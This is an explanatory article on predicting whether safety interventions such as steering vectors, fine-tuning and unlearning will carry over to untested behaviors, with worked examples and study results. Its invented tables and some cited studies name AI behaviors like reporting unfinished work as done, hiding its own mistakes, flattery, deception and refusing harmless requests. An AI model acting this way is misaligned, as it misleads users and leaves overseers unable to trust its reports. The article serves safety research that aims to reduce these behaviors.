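# Predicting in advance whether a safety intervention will work on a new behavior

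## What is being predicted, and from what information

Developers of large language models often change a finished model to make it safer, for example so that it flatters its users less, refuses dangerous requests more reliably, or loses knowledge it should not have. Such a change is an intervention. Developers can check its effect only on behaviors they have a test for, but the model will show many others once people use it. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether they can predict the effect on an untested behavior from information that is easier to get than full test results. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write more generally in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that how a model comes to behave as it does is "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

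A team might have an intervention against flattery that makes a model praise bad essays less often on the team's test prompts. The team wants to know whether the same change will also reduce a kind of deception that nobody has tested, in which the model reports that it finished a task when it did not. It might, because both behaviors can leave a user believing something false. Bengio and colleagues define sycophancy as a tendency to flatter or validate users even when that means giving inaccurate information, and deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal. But a model can deceive without praising anyone, and it may not produce the two behaviors in the same way.

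The team could test this directly by writing prompts that give the model a chance to deceive, running the original and changed models on them, having people or another model grade the answers, and comparing the results. This takes work, and the team would have to repeat it for each new behavior. A forecast is useful if it takes much less work and is right often enough.

### Steering, fine-tuning and unlearning

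The team's intervention is a steering vector. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, its activations. Steering changes that list while the model runs. In its simplest form, which *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) takes as its basic setting, the change is one addition:

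h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation vector that the model has computed at a chosen layer and token position. The steering vector v has the same number of entries and represents a direction. The number α sets the strength of the push, and its sign determines whether the push goes along v or against it. The result, h', replaces h as the input to the remaining layers. With three entries instead of the usual thousands, h = (2, 1, 0), v = (1, 0, −1) and α = −0.5 give h' = h + αv = (1.5, 1, 0.5). A common way to obtain v is to subtract the average activations over plain answers from the average over flattering ones. The vector then points from plain towards flattering, so the team sets α below zero to reduce flattery. The arithmetic is easy, but the effect on the output is hard to forecast because, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, it depends on the state to which the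 fixed vector is added and on everything the later layers compute from it.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. It changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine every computation, whereas steering leaves them unchanged. In its simplest form, the developer shows the model prompts x with desired answers y and adjusts the weights to increase log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y after x. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. A developer can switch steering off and recover the original model, but fine-tuning is hard to undo and can erase abilities that the model had before. A forecaster can examine a steering vector before anyone applies it, but the weight changes from fine-tuning do not exist until the run ends, so a forecast made before then can draw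 only on the dataset and the original model.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or abilities. Many methods reverse the sign of ordinary fine-tuning, adjusting the weights to lower log π(y | x) on a "forget set" of unwanted examples. This can damage the whole model, so developers usually add a second term that rewards it for staying as it was on a "retain set". Researchers disagree about what counts as success. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for a strict guarantee that the changed model is approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the forget set. Much of what the literature calls unlearning aims at less, such as refusal or a lower probability for certain answers. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, draw a similar line between methods intended to remove knowledge and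 methods intended only to suppress its expression. What a forecaster has to predict depends on which meaning is used. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a developer must make a model unlearn a set of worked mathematical solutions. The model may stop answering the questions in that set but still use the skill it got from them to solve other hard problems, so a forecast of "success" would be right about those questions but could be wrong about the skill.

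### Intended effect, carry-over and disturbance

The flattery team could mean at least three things by "Will the vector work?" Efficacy is whether the vector reduces flattery. Carry-over is whether it also reduces deception, which nobody designed it to do. Disturbance is whether it changes something the team wanted to keep, such as a kind tone towards a grieving user or agreement with users who are right.

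Ostermann and colleagues list generalization (the change also applies in settings absent from training) and specificity (the change has little effect on unrelated behaviors) as separate criteria for any method of adapting a model. The two can conflict, since a vector that affects only flattery would be perfectly specific but would do nothing to reduce deception.

As measurements, though, carry-over and disturbance are the same thing. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) calls the behavior that a vector steers the source behavior, and any behavior whose response is measured a target behavior. In a grid with one row per source and one column per target, the diagonal cells hold self-effects, such as the flattery vector's effect on flattery, so good results on flattery fill only one cell of that vector's row. All other cells hold side effects, including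 welcome ones such as a drop in deception.

Predicting carry-over still differs in practice from predicting disturbance. Carry-over concerns one behavior that the team can name and describe, whereas disturbance concerns an open list of behaviors, including some that nobody on the team has thought of. No forecasting method can predict the effect on those.

### Kinds of novelty

The smallest change is to new prompts, where the behavior stays the same but the wording, topic or language differs. For example, the team built its vector on feedback about English essays and now tries it on business plans or in Korean. A new behavior, such as deception, is a larger change. A new model is a different kind of change, because its activations generally differ in length and meaning from the old model's. The old vector normally doesn't work there, but the team can reuse its procedure for making vectors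 or its rule for forecasting their effects. The intervention method can also be new, as when someone fits a forecasting rule to steering results and then applies it to a fine-tuning run.

Several of these can occur together, and an error rate measured under one does not establish the error rate under the others. Testing on new prompts is a weak substitute for testing on new behaviors, because a forecaster given results showing that flattery responds to steering on a hundred prompts can do well on another prompt simply because flattery is easy to steer.

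A behavior can also be new either as the source, which is steered, or as the target, which is measured. The flattery team has a familiar source and a new target. A team that has just made its first vector for modesty, for example, has a new source and may want to know its effect on targets that others have measured many times. Ong and colleagues test these situations separately by hiding from the forecaster either all results of steering one behavior or all measurements of one target.

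Whether a behavior is new to the forecaster matters as much as whether it is new to the intervention. If a forecasting rule was fitted to the effects of twenty earlier vectors on deception, its success in predicting the flattery vector's effect on deception is little evidence that it would work for a behavior new to both the rule and the vector. A behavior also isn't new just because it has a different name. "Flattery" and "insincere compliments" may be listed separately, but a forecaster fitted to data on one has in effect been fitted to data on the other. There is no sharp boundary between old and new behaviors, so any claim about new behaviors depends on how different they are from the old ones.

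### Forecasts ordered by the information they use

At a minimum, a forecaster needs a written description of flattery, deception, and what the vector does. A researcher or a language model reads the description and estimates whether the intervention will work. They can do this for any intervention, even on a model they can't access. However, if the same description applies to two models and the vector acts differently in them, the forecast must be wrong about at least one.

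The team can also use activations from the unmodified model. It records them on ordinary prompts and trains a probe, a simple classifier or regression that estimates from them how deceptive a text is. Suppose the probe computes its score as r·h, multiplying each activation in h by a learned weight in r and adding up the products. Steering at the same layer would then change the score by r·(h + αv) − r·h = α(r·v). The team can calculate this change without steering the model, and a negative value predicts less deception. The prediction assumes that the activations the probe relies on also control what the model writes, but a probe can detect deception from activations that don't cause it.

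Forecasters can also use the training data, mainly when the intervention is fine-tuning or an unlearning method that works by training. The dataset exists before the run, so they can search it for unintended patterns that the model might learn. For example, a dataset meant to reduce flattery may contain blunt answers that are also careless about facts, and a model trained on it could become careless as well as blunt.

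Results measured on other behaviors are more informative, because they come from interventions that somebody has run. If those evaluations exist, the team may know how its vector changed ten other behaviors, or how other vectors changed deception. It can then use the result of the most similar case, or an average, as its prediction.

Short of a complete test, the start of an actual run provides the most information. The team applies the vector, gives the model a prompt from the deception test, stops it after a few tokens, and uses the activations up to that point to predict how the full answer would have turned out.

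Strictly, a team forecasts an intervention's effect on deception only if it makes the prediction before running the changed model on any prompt meant to test for deception. The prediction can use descriptions, activations of the original model, training data, and results measured on other behaviors. Ong and colleagues are stricter about that last source. They count methods that need measured steering results as reference points, because a developer with an untried vector would not have those results. Prediction from the first tokens of a response is a partial test. It avoids most of the text generation and the grading, but it still requires running the changed model on prompts that give deception a chance to appear. It therefore cannot help anyone decide whether to begin an expensive fine-tuning run, and its accuracy should not be compared directly with that of a forecast from a description.

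### Scores, with ten imagined behaviors

Some forecasts rank behaviors by expected effect, and others give a verdict such as "works" or "fails". The table shows both for ten behaviors that the flattery vector might also reduce. All the entries are invented. Rank 1 is the largest reduction, and "works" means the reduction reaches a threshold the team set in advance. The forecaster predicts "works" for the eight behaviors it ranks highest.

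| Behavior | Forecast rank | Measured rank | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated grades for the user's work | 1 | 2 | works | works |
| Agreement with a false claim | 2 | 1 | works | works |
| Dropping a correct answer under pressure | 3 | 5 | works | works |
| Excessive apology | 4 | 3 | works | works |
| Softening bad news | 5 | 4 | works | works |
| Overstated confidence | 6 | 8 | works | works |
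| Reporting unfinished work as done | 7 | 10 | works | fails |
| Hiding its own mistake | 8 | 6 | works | works |
| Inventing sources | 9 | 7 | fails | works |
| Refusing harmless requests | 10 | 9 | fails | fails |

Spearman correlation measures how closely the two rankings agree, from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For n behaviors without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a behavior's two ranks. The squared differences here add up to 30, so the correlation is 1 − 180/990, or about 0.82. Ranks suit this subject because the measurements often come from a judge that grades answers on a short scale, and nobody knows whether the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 3 to 4. The team would be less satisfied than a correlation of 0.82 suggests, because the worst miss in the table is the deceptive behavior that prompted the question.

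Eight of the ten verdicts are correct, an accuracy of 80%. Always predicting "works", without any information, would give the same accuracy, because eight of the ten behaviors respond to the intervention.

Macro-F1 distinguishes the two forecasters. For each class, precision is the share of the forecaster's verdicts for that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the forecaster identifies. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores, with every class weighted equally. The forecaster in the table has a precision and a recall of 7/8 on "works" and of 1/2 on "fails", so its F1 scores are 0.88 and 0.50 and its macro-F1 is 0.69. The constant forecaster scores 0.89 on "works" but 0 on "fails", because it never predicts "fails", so its macro-F1 is 0.44.

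The false omission rate, the share of cases forecast to be safe that in fact fail, is the measure closest to the developer's decision. If the team skipped the direct test wherever the forecast was "works", it would skip eight tests and miss one failure, a rate of 12.5%. If it relied on the constant forecaster, it would skip all ten tests and miss two failures, a rate of 20%, which is the base rate of failure. A low rate alone proves little, because a forecaster that predicted "works" only for inflated grades would have a rate of zero but save the team only one test. With so few cases, one different result among those eight behaviors would also move the 12.5% rate to 0 or 25%.

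Weather forecasters had the same problem in the nineteenth century. In 1884, J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of a series of tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States had been correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that this figure included every correct forecast of no tornado. Tornadoes occurred in only 51 of the 2,803 cases, so someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 98% of the time.

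## How often steering works on a new behavior, and whether the vector's geometry tells

Suppose the flattery team now wants to steer modesty, a behavior it has no vector for. It first needs texts that show modesty and texts that don't, and these are also its first evidence about whether steering will work.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, describe the standard recipe, contrastive activation addition. The researcher collects N multiple-choice questions, each with one answer that shows the behavior and one that does not. One such question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, and choosing the 10 dollars counts as short-sighted. The model reads every question twice, once with each answer filled in, and the researcher records the activations at a chosen layer, at the position of the answer. If aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are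 the two recordings for question i, their difference is

Δᵢ = aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻

and the steering vector is the average of all N differences:

v = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N

This equals the average positive activation minus the average negative one, hence the name "difference of means". Averaging should cancel whatever is peculiar to a single question. The resulting vector captures the behavior, if the model represents it in roughly the same direction each time, plus anything else that consistently separates the positive answers from the negative ones.

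### Good averages, unreliable single cases

Earlier papers had mostly reported average effects on prompts like those used to build the vector, while Tan and colleagues looked at individual questions. They built vectors for 40 datasets, most of them from a collection of model-written tests of personality and risky behavior, and steered two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They measured the effect with logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. At each of seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that shows the behavior. They then fitted a straight line to these differences across the steering strengths and used its slope as the steerability. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behavior it should strengthen.

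Slopes varied widely between questions in every dataset, and in several, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. A modesty vector that works on average could therefore still make the model more boastful with a large minority of users.

Part of the variation came from which letter labeled the behavior. Tan and colleagues had balanced the examples so that the behavior appeared equally often under answer "A" and answer "B", but many vectors worked much better when it appeared under one particular letter. The favored letter was "B" on a dataset about accepting correction and "A" on one about self-awareness. The letter explained a large part of the variation in some datasets and little of it in others.

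They also tried the vectors on new prompts with added instructions to show or suppress the behavior. Datasets that had been easy to steer mostly stayed easy: the Spearman correlation between steerability on the original and the altered prompts was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. The effects were weaker on average, though, and some datasets fell far from the trend. Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly on both sets of prompts. This is inconvenient because developers usually steer a model towards behavior it doesn't show by itself.

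The two models also agreed fairly well on which datasets were easy to steer, with a correlation of 0.769 on ordinary prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found similar stability across prompt styles. Braun built vectors for 36 datasets from the same collection using seven styles, with or without instructions and worked examples. Vectors for the same dataset often pointed in quite different directions, but largely the same datasets were easy to steer whichever style was used. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test questions, and the share in single datasets ranged from 3% to 50%. So success depends a good deal on the behavior, or at least on the dataset used to represent it, and a forecaster has reason to look for properties that might predict it.

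### Fifty behaviors in free text

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used a broader test than a choice between two letters by having Llama 3.1 8B write full answers while they steered it towards 50 behaviors. For each behavior, they combined 20 questions with five prompts that should elicit it and five that should elicit its opposite or a neutral answer, which gave 200 examples. The steering vector was the difference between the two groups' mean activations at layer 15. GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 to 100 for the behavior, for coherence and for relevance to the question. For comparison, they also told the unsteered model in the prompt which character to play. The table gives the average behavior scores for four of their five categories.

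| Category | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviors (sycophancy, deception, manipulation) | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes (pirate, vegan advocate) | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures (Marie Curie, Alan Turing) | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak explain the pattern by what each behavior requires. A vector can strengthen a personality trait because the model already has that disposition, but playing Marie Curie takes biographical knowledge that a single added direction does not supply. If they are right, a team could roughly forecast whether steering will work from the behavior's category alone, and modesty, as a personality trait, would look promising.

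I would not be the only reader to hesitate here, since their own sweep over steering strengths puts the categories in a different order.

In that sweep, persona archetypes and style cues peaked highest, while personality traits and misaligned behaviors peaked lower and declined sooner. The grades measure how strongly the steered answers show a behavior, not how much steering changed it, so a trait the model already shows gets a high score whether or not steering strengthens it.

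As steering strength increased, most behaviors became more pronounced, peaked at a low or moderate strength, and then faded as the text became incoherent. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, and many were evidently off topic. Two models that were prompted instead averaged 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance and about 88 for coherence.

### Steering under a limit on lost ability

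A developer can avoid some of this damage by choosing the steering strength carefully. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measures how much steering is still possible when the developer limits the loss of ability. The study covers four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and seven behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Raj steered each behavior up and down in each model, for 56 cases in total.

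In each case Raj built vectors from one set of questions and used a second set to pick the layer where steering had the most effect. Raj then chose the strength that changed the behavior most while keeping losses on three ability tests (general knowledge, science questions and common sense) within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj compared this limit with the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval for the loss. Raj then fixed these settings and tested their effect on both behavior and ability with new questions.

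With the 1-point budget, 32 of the 56 cases had no usable strength above zero. Of the other 24, 23 still changed the behavior on new questions but only 9 stayed within the budget, so 37.5% passed both tests. With 3 points, 40 of 55 passed (72.7%), and with 5 points, 43 of 56 passed (76.8%). Counting the cases without a usable strength as failures lowers the 1-point success rate to 9 of 56, or 16%. Raj notes that some of those failures may be noise, because a test of this size can hardly confirm a loss below one point.

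The effect on behavior was easy to predict from the earlier questions, as gains on the second set and on the final test had a Spearman correlation of 0.945. But this is only the weak kind of novelty, because the prompts were new but Raj had already steered and measured the behavior.

Results on other tests were less predictable. At the 3-point settings, accuracy on school-level math problems, which the budget did not cover, fell by 10.2 points on average, although the loss was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. Raj also had the models write free text for three of the behaviors, and a language model graded it from 0 to 4. Sycophancy responded as intended, averaging 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 unsteered and 2.77 when steered up. Steering refusal down lowered it from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering it up also lowered it, to 2.51. Steering hallucination in either direction raised it from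 1.86 to about 2.08. So even though multiple-choice results measure the effect of steering directly, they did not reliably predict free text for two of the three behaviors. Any predictor checked only against multiple-choice results has the same weakness.

### Three measures of the examples

Before steering anything, the modesty team can compute three quantities from its pairs. The simplest is the distance between the average positive and the average negative activation, which is the length of the steering vector:

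D = ‖v‖

Directional agreement is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the vector:

C = average of (Δᵢ · v) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 if all differences point the same way. A difference at right angles to the vector contributes 0, and one that points away from it contributes a negative number.

Separability asks how much the two groups overlap along the vector. The team reduces each activation a to its position on that line, p = (a · v) / ‖v‖, and computes the discriminability index:

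d′ = |mean(p⁺) − mean(p⁻)| / √[(var(p⁺) + var(p⁻)) / 2]

The numerator equals D, so d′ is the distance in units of the groups' typical spread.

The following invented example has two entries per activation instead of thousands, and four pairs for each of two behaviors.

| Pair | Negative (both behaviors) | Modesty: positive | Modesty: difference | Tact: positive | Tact: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
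| 1 | (−1, 0) | (3, 3) | (4, 3) | (11, 9) | (12, 9) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (5, −3) | (4, −3) | (13, −9) | (12, −9) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (3, −3) | (4, −3) | (−5, 3) | (−4, 3) |
| 4 | (1, 0) | (5, 3) | (4, 3) | (−3, −3) | (−4, −3) |

Both sets of differences average to (4, 0), so the two behaviors have the same steering vector and the same distance, D = 4. Every modesty difference has a cosine of 4/5 with the vector, so C = 0.8. Two of the tact differences have a cosine of 0.8 and two have a cosine of −0.8, so C = 0. The positions along the vector are the first entries, and their variance in the negative group is 1 for both behaviors. In the positive group, the variance is 1 for modesty, so d′ = 4/√1 = 4, and 65 for tact, so d′ = 4/√33, or about 0.70.

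In pair 3, steering with v moves the negative activation from (−1, 0) to (3, 0). Its distance from its positive partner falls from 5 to 3 for modesty but rises from 5 to about 8.5 for tact. If the positions reflect how the model treats that question, steering for tact backfires on it, as steering did on many questions in Tan and colleagues' datasets.

Distance doesn't capture this because it is the average of ‖Δᵢ‖ times the cosine, so two long differences in the right direction outweigh two short ones in the wrong direction. Agreement doesn't depend on length and weights each pair equally.

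### Results for distance, agreement and separability

Across 50 behaviors, Bas and Novak found that greater separation between positive and negative examples did not go with better steering. The Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits, was −0.045, and the Spearman correlation was −0.122. A rough 95% interval around the Pearson value runs from −0.32 to 0.24, so a weak positive relation is possible but a strong one is not. When they built vectors from more examples, the raw distance shrank while steering improved.

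Bas and Novak describe the separation in this result inconsistently. They first call it a difference between activations, but in the statistical analysis they call it a difference in how strongly the example texts express the behavior. Only the activation difference corresponds to D.

Braun tested agreement and separability on the 36 multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B, using 250 pairs to build each vector and 500 other questions to test it. Higher agreement and higher d′ were each significantly associated with larger steering effects and with fewer questions where steering moved the answer the wrong way. In the six most steerable datasets, the differences lay close to the vector's direction, while in the six least steerable they were scattered, some at right angles to it. Vectors for the more steerable datasets also stabilized in direction after fewer examples.

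These findings conflict less than they seem to. Braun measured the change in the model's preference between two answers, whereas Bas and Novak measured the level of a behavior in free text. Length still has some value in Braun's data, since individual differences tended to be longer in the more steerable datasets. Braun's data also support the claim that consistency among the examples carries information about success, at least in one model, at one layer, with one answer format. In a shorter paper on the same experiments, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), the researchers expect the relation to hold for other methods that add a fixed vector, but are not sure about methods that transform activations more flexibly.

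The correlation across 36 datasets also falls short of a forecast for the modesty team, because Braun did not fit a cutoff on some behaviors and then count its errors on others. The team could compute C for its pairs and learn whether modesty looks more or less promising than other behaviors, but it would not know how high C must be to go ahead.

Computing C or d′ also saves only a modest amount of work, because the team must first write or collect a few hundred contrasting pairs, and once it has them, a multiple-choice test of the vector takes little more effort. The measures save more work if the real test is laborious, such as long conversations with human graders, but no one in these studies checked them against a test like that. One goal Braun sets for later work is to predict steerability from a description of the behavior alone, which would remove the need for examples.

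### Screening sparse-autoencoder features

A team can also get steering directions without writing any pairs, from a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate small network that rewrites a model's activation vector as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, with most of the weights at zero:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each dictionary entry is a feature. Its weight z is above zero only on some texts, which often share a recognizable theme. Its direction d can serve as a steering vector. A dictionary may hold tens of thousands of features, far too many to try one by one.

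*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested whether statistics from the unsteered model can identify the features that steer cleanly, meaning with high stability and low collateral spread. Stability is high if adding the feature changes the model's output scores in the same direction in every context. Collateral spread is the number of later-layer features that the intervention disturbs, relative to the size of its effect on the output.

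Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models and recorded both outcomes. The predictors included how closely other directions in the dictionary crowd a feature's direction, which features tend to be active together with it, and how strongly its direction would shift the output scores if it acted on them directly. Duan fitted a regression on four fifths of the features and used it to predict the outcomes for the rest. Duan compared it with two simple baselines, one using only how often a feature is active and the other using only how strongly it is active.

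In a second test, Duan ranked features that were not used to fit the regression, then steered with the highest- and lowest-ranked ones on new text. The table shows the average improvement in Spearman correlation over each baseline across eight outcome measures, and the results for the features predicted to be clean or messy.

| Model | Gain over frequency | Gain over strength | Stability: clean vs messy | Collateral: clean vs messy |
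|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.61 vs 0.54 | 3.49 vs 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.88 vs 0.80 | 0.68 vs 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.17 vs 0.21 (not significant) | 0.43 vs 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.22 vs 0.21 (not significant) | 0.21 vs 0.28 |

The regression beat both baselines in all four models. It was less dependable for choosing features, because it improved both collateral spread and stability only in GPT-2 small, the oldest of the four. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced collateral spread by about a quarter but had no clear effect on stability. When Duan switched to a Llama dictionary four times as large, the regression still beat the baselines, but choosing features with it now improved stability rather than collateral spread.

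The most informative single predictor also differed between models. In GPT-2 small, for example, it was crowding, while in Llama the direct effect on output scores best predicted collateral spread. A developer with a new model would therefore have to steer with a few hundred features and refit the regression. The developer could then make forecasts for the remaining features without steering.

Unlike the measures for contrasting pairs, this one has passed a test on unseen cases. But it predicts an intervention's stability and collateral spread, not whether it will produce the behavior a team wants. A feature that reliably makes the model mention bridges would score well on stability but be useless to a team that wants modesty. Collateral spread counts disturbed features, not disturbed behaviors, so a low count does not rule out that the model has become more deceptive.

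### Why geometry is not enough

Distance can be large for reasons unrelated to the behavior. If the modest example answers are also shorter and more formal, the vector includes length and formality. Activations also differ in scale between layers and models, so a distance of 4 may be large in one layer or model and small in another. Agreement and d′ correct for scale and show whether the examples have a common direction, but they can't distinguish modesty from formality, because consistently formal examples would agree just as well.

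They also describe only the layer where the team records the activations, and later layers may not use the direction. For example, in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), a probe on Gemma 2 2B could tell two groups of examples apart with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at the early layers did not change the output.

Billa's own predictor takes the model's output into account. It applies the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for the next token, to an earlier layer's activations and counts how often the correct token already ranks first. In five models, across 24 simple concepts with two possible answers each, the highest count at any layer had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Part of this correlation is trivial, because concepts with a count near zero did not respond to steering. Without them,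 the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two models but stayed at 0.84 or more in the other three.

Billa had matched the 24 concepts closely in format. Across a more varied set of tasks, with different prompt formats and numbers of answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant. Modesty and deception differ from each other at least as much as the tasks in that set, and no single next token expresses either.

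*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes a limit that better examples would not remove. A space with d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents more independent concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap, and steering one concept also moves others. Results can therefore be irregular even when the vector is well built.

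A developer also needs to know how strongly to steer and whether steering one behavior will change another, and neither agreement nor separability measures these. The team computes C and d′ before choosing the steering strength α, and because the effect of α follows an inverted U, a good vector fails if α is too large. Agreement among pairs about flattery contains no information about deception, so predicting whether a flattery vector will also change deception requires something that relates the two behaviors, such as the cosine between their vectors.

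Last, C and d′ don't show which inputs steering will fail on, because each gives one number for a whole behavior. A dataset with a good value can still contain many questions on which steering backfires. To catch those, a developer has to forecast each case separately. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tries to do this by predicting whether steering will succeed before the model has written the full answer.

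## Predicting steering success from the first few tokens

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Chenrui Fan and colleagues use the first six tokens of a steered answer to predict whether steering will succeed, with a separate prediction for each combination of prompt and steering strength.

### 1.4 million graded answers

Fan and colleagues needed many steered answers with known outcomes to learn what success looks like early on. They listed 150 concepts, 50 at each of three levels. Low-level concepts concern the surface of the text, such as emojis or exactly three bullet points. Mid-level concepts concern the manner of writing, such as sarcasm or an explicit warning. High-level concepts concern the persona, topic or framing of the whole answer, such as writing as a lawyer. They steered three small models toward each concept on the same 50 prompts, including a request for a cookie recipe.

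For each concept, they generated 50 texts that show it and 50 that don't, and built two vectors from them. The first was the difference between the two groups' mean activations. The second, a probe-based vector, was the weights of a linear classifier trained to tell the two groups' activations apart. They used 45 strengths for the first vector and 18 for the second, which gave 150 × 50 × 63 × 3, or about 1.42 million, answers. They call this dataset ASTEER.

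GPT-5-nano labeled an answer under-steered if it was sensible but lacked the concept, successful if it showed the concept and still answered the prompt, and over-steered if it no longer answered the prompt, for example because it was a long row of emojis. Three people also labeled 600 randomly chosen answers. Their agreement with GPT-5-nano, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.83. Agreement between GPT-5-nano and the stronger GPT-5.5 was 0.74. GPT-5-nano's labels are good but not exact, so some of the predictor's apparent errors will be labeling errors.

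The table shows the percentage of successful answers, leaving out pairs of prompt and concept where the unsteered model already showed the concept.

| Model | Vector | All concepts | Low-level | Mid-level | High-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Difference of means | 18.7 | 10.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Probe-based | 10.7 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Difference of means | 22.2 | 12.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
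| Gemma 2 2B | Probe-based | 23.2 | 14.7 | 29.8 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Difference of means | 16.1 | 9.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Probe-based | 18.4 | 10.4 | 24.5 | 21.8 |

These rates pool all tested strengths, including many that are far too weak or too strong, so a team that tuned α would do better. As α rises, answers shift from under-steered to over-steered, and success follows the same inverted U as in Bas and Novak's sweep. The best α depends heavily on the concept and somewhat less on the prompt. For some concepts, the shift happens within a narrow range of α, with few successes in between. On Qwen and Gemma, probe-based vectors also needed strengths about 20 times as large as difference-of-means vectors did. So a team can't simply copy a strength that worked elsewhere.

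Low-level concepts were the hardest to steer in all six settings, perhaps partly because they include precise formats. A vector that gives the same push at every token has no obvious way to produce exactly three bullet points and then stop.

### Two runs over the same tokens

To use the predictor, SteerBoost, the model first generates a few tokens with the steering vector applied. It then rereads the prompt and those tokens without the vector. Both runs process the same text, so any difference between their activations comes from steering. If the model instead wrote a separate answer without steering, the activations would also differ because the words differ.

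Let h̃ be the activation in the steered run and h the activation at the same token and layer in the unsteered run. The two most informative features are

steering affinity = cos(h̃, v)

deviation alignment = cos(h̃ − h, v)

where v is the steering vector. Steering affinity measures how closely the steered activation points along v, and deviation alignment how closely the change caused by steering does.

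Suppose v = (1, 0) and h = (2, 2) at some later layer. If steering changes the activation there to (4, 3), the affinity is 4/5 = 0.80. The change is (2, 1), so the alignment is 2/√5, or about 0.89. If steering changes it to (3, −1) instead, the affinity rises to 0.95 but the alignment drops to 0.32, because most of the change, (1, −3), is perpendicular to v.

At the layer where the team adds the vector, the change is exactly αv, so the alignment is always 1 and carries no information. The later layers matter because they can redirect that change or cancel part of it, and agreement and d′ leave them out.

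SteerBoost calculates such features at tokens 1, 2, 4 and 6 and at seven layers, from the steering layer to 15 layers after it. It adds the size of the change, how well the activation keeps its original direction, how these values vary from token to token, the length of v, and α. It feeds all of these features into boosted decision trees, each of which sorts cases by thresholds on the features. Training fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the sum of the trees' outputs determines the forecast.

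For difference-of-means vectors, features from the first two tokens accounted for over 75% of the trees' total reliance on token-level features. This is encouraging because generating two tokens takes little compute, but most concepts on the list can show up early in an answer. Fan and colleagues did not test behaviors that may appear late, such as a false report of finished work at the end of a long task.

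### Errors on familiar and new concepts

Fan and colleagues trained SteerBoost on 120 concepts and held out 30, ten from each level. They tested it on the held-out concepts, and on the 120 training concepts with prompts that had not been paired with those concepts in training. The table gives macro-F1 for both tests, and for trees given only the vector's length and α. A forecaster that always gave the same answer could score at most 0.33.

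| Vector and model | Familiar, all features | Familiar, length and α only | New, all features | New, length and α only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, Qwen3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Difference of means, Gemma 2 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means, Llama 3.2 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Probe-based, Qwen3 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Probe-based, Gemma 2 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
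| Probe-based, Llama 3.2 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Fan and colleagues summarize the result for difference-of-means vectors on new concepts as about 0.72, the top of the range in the table.

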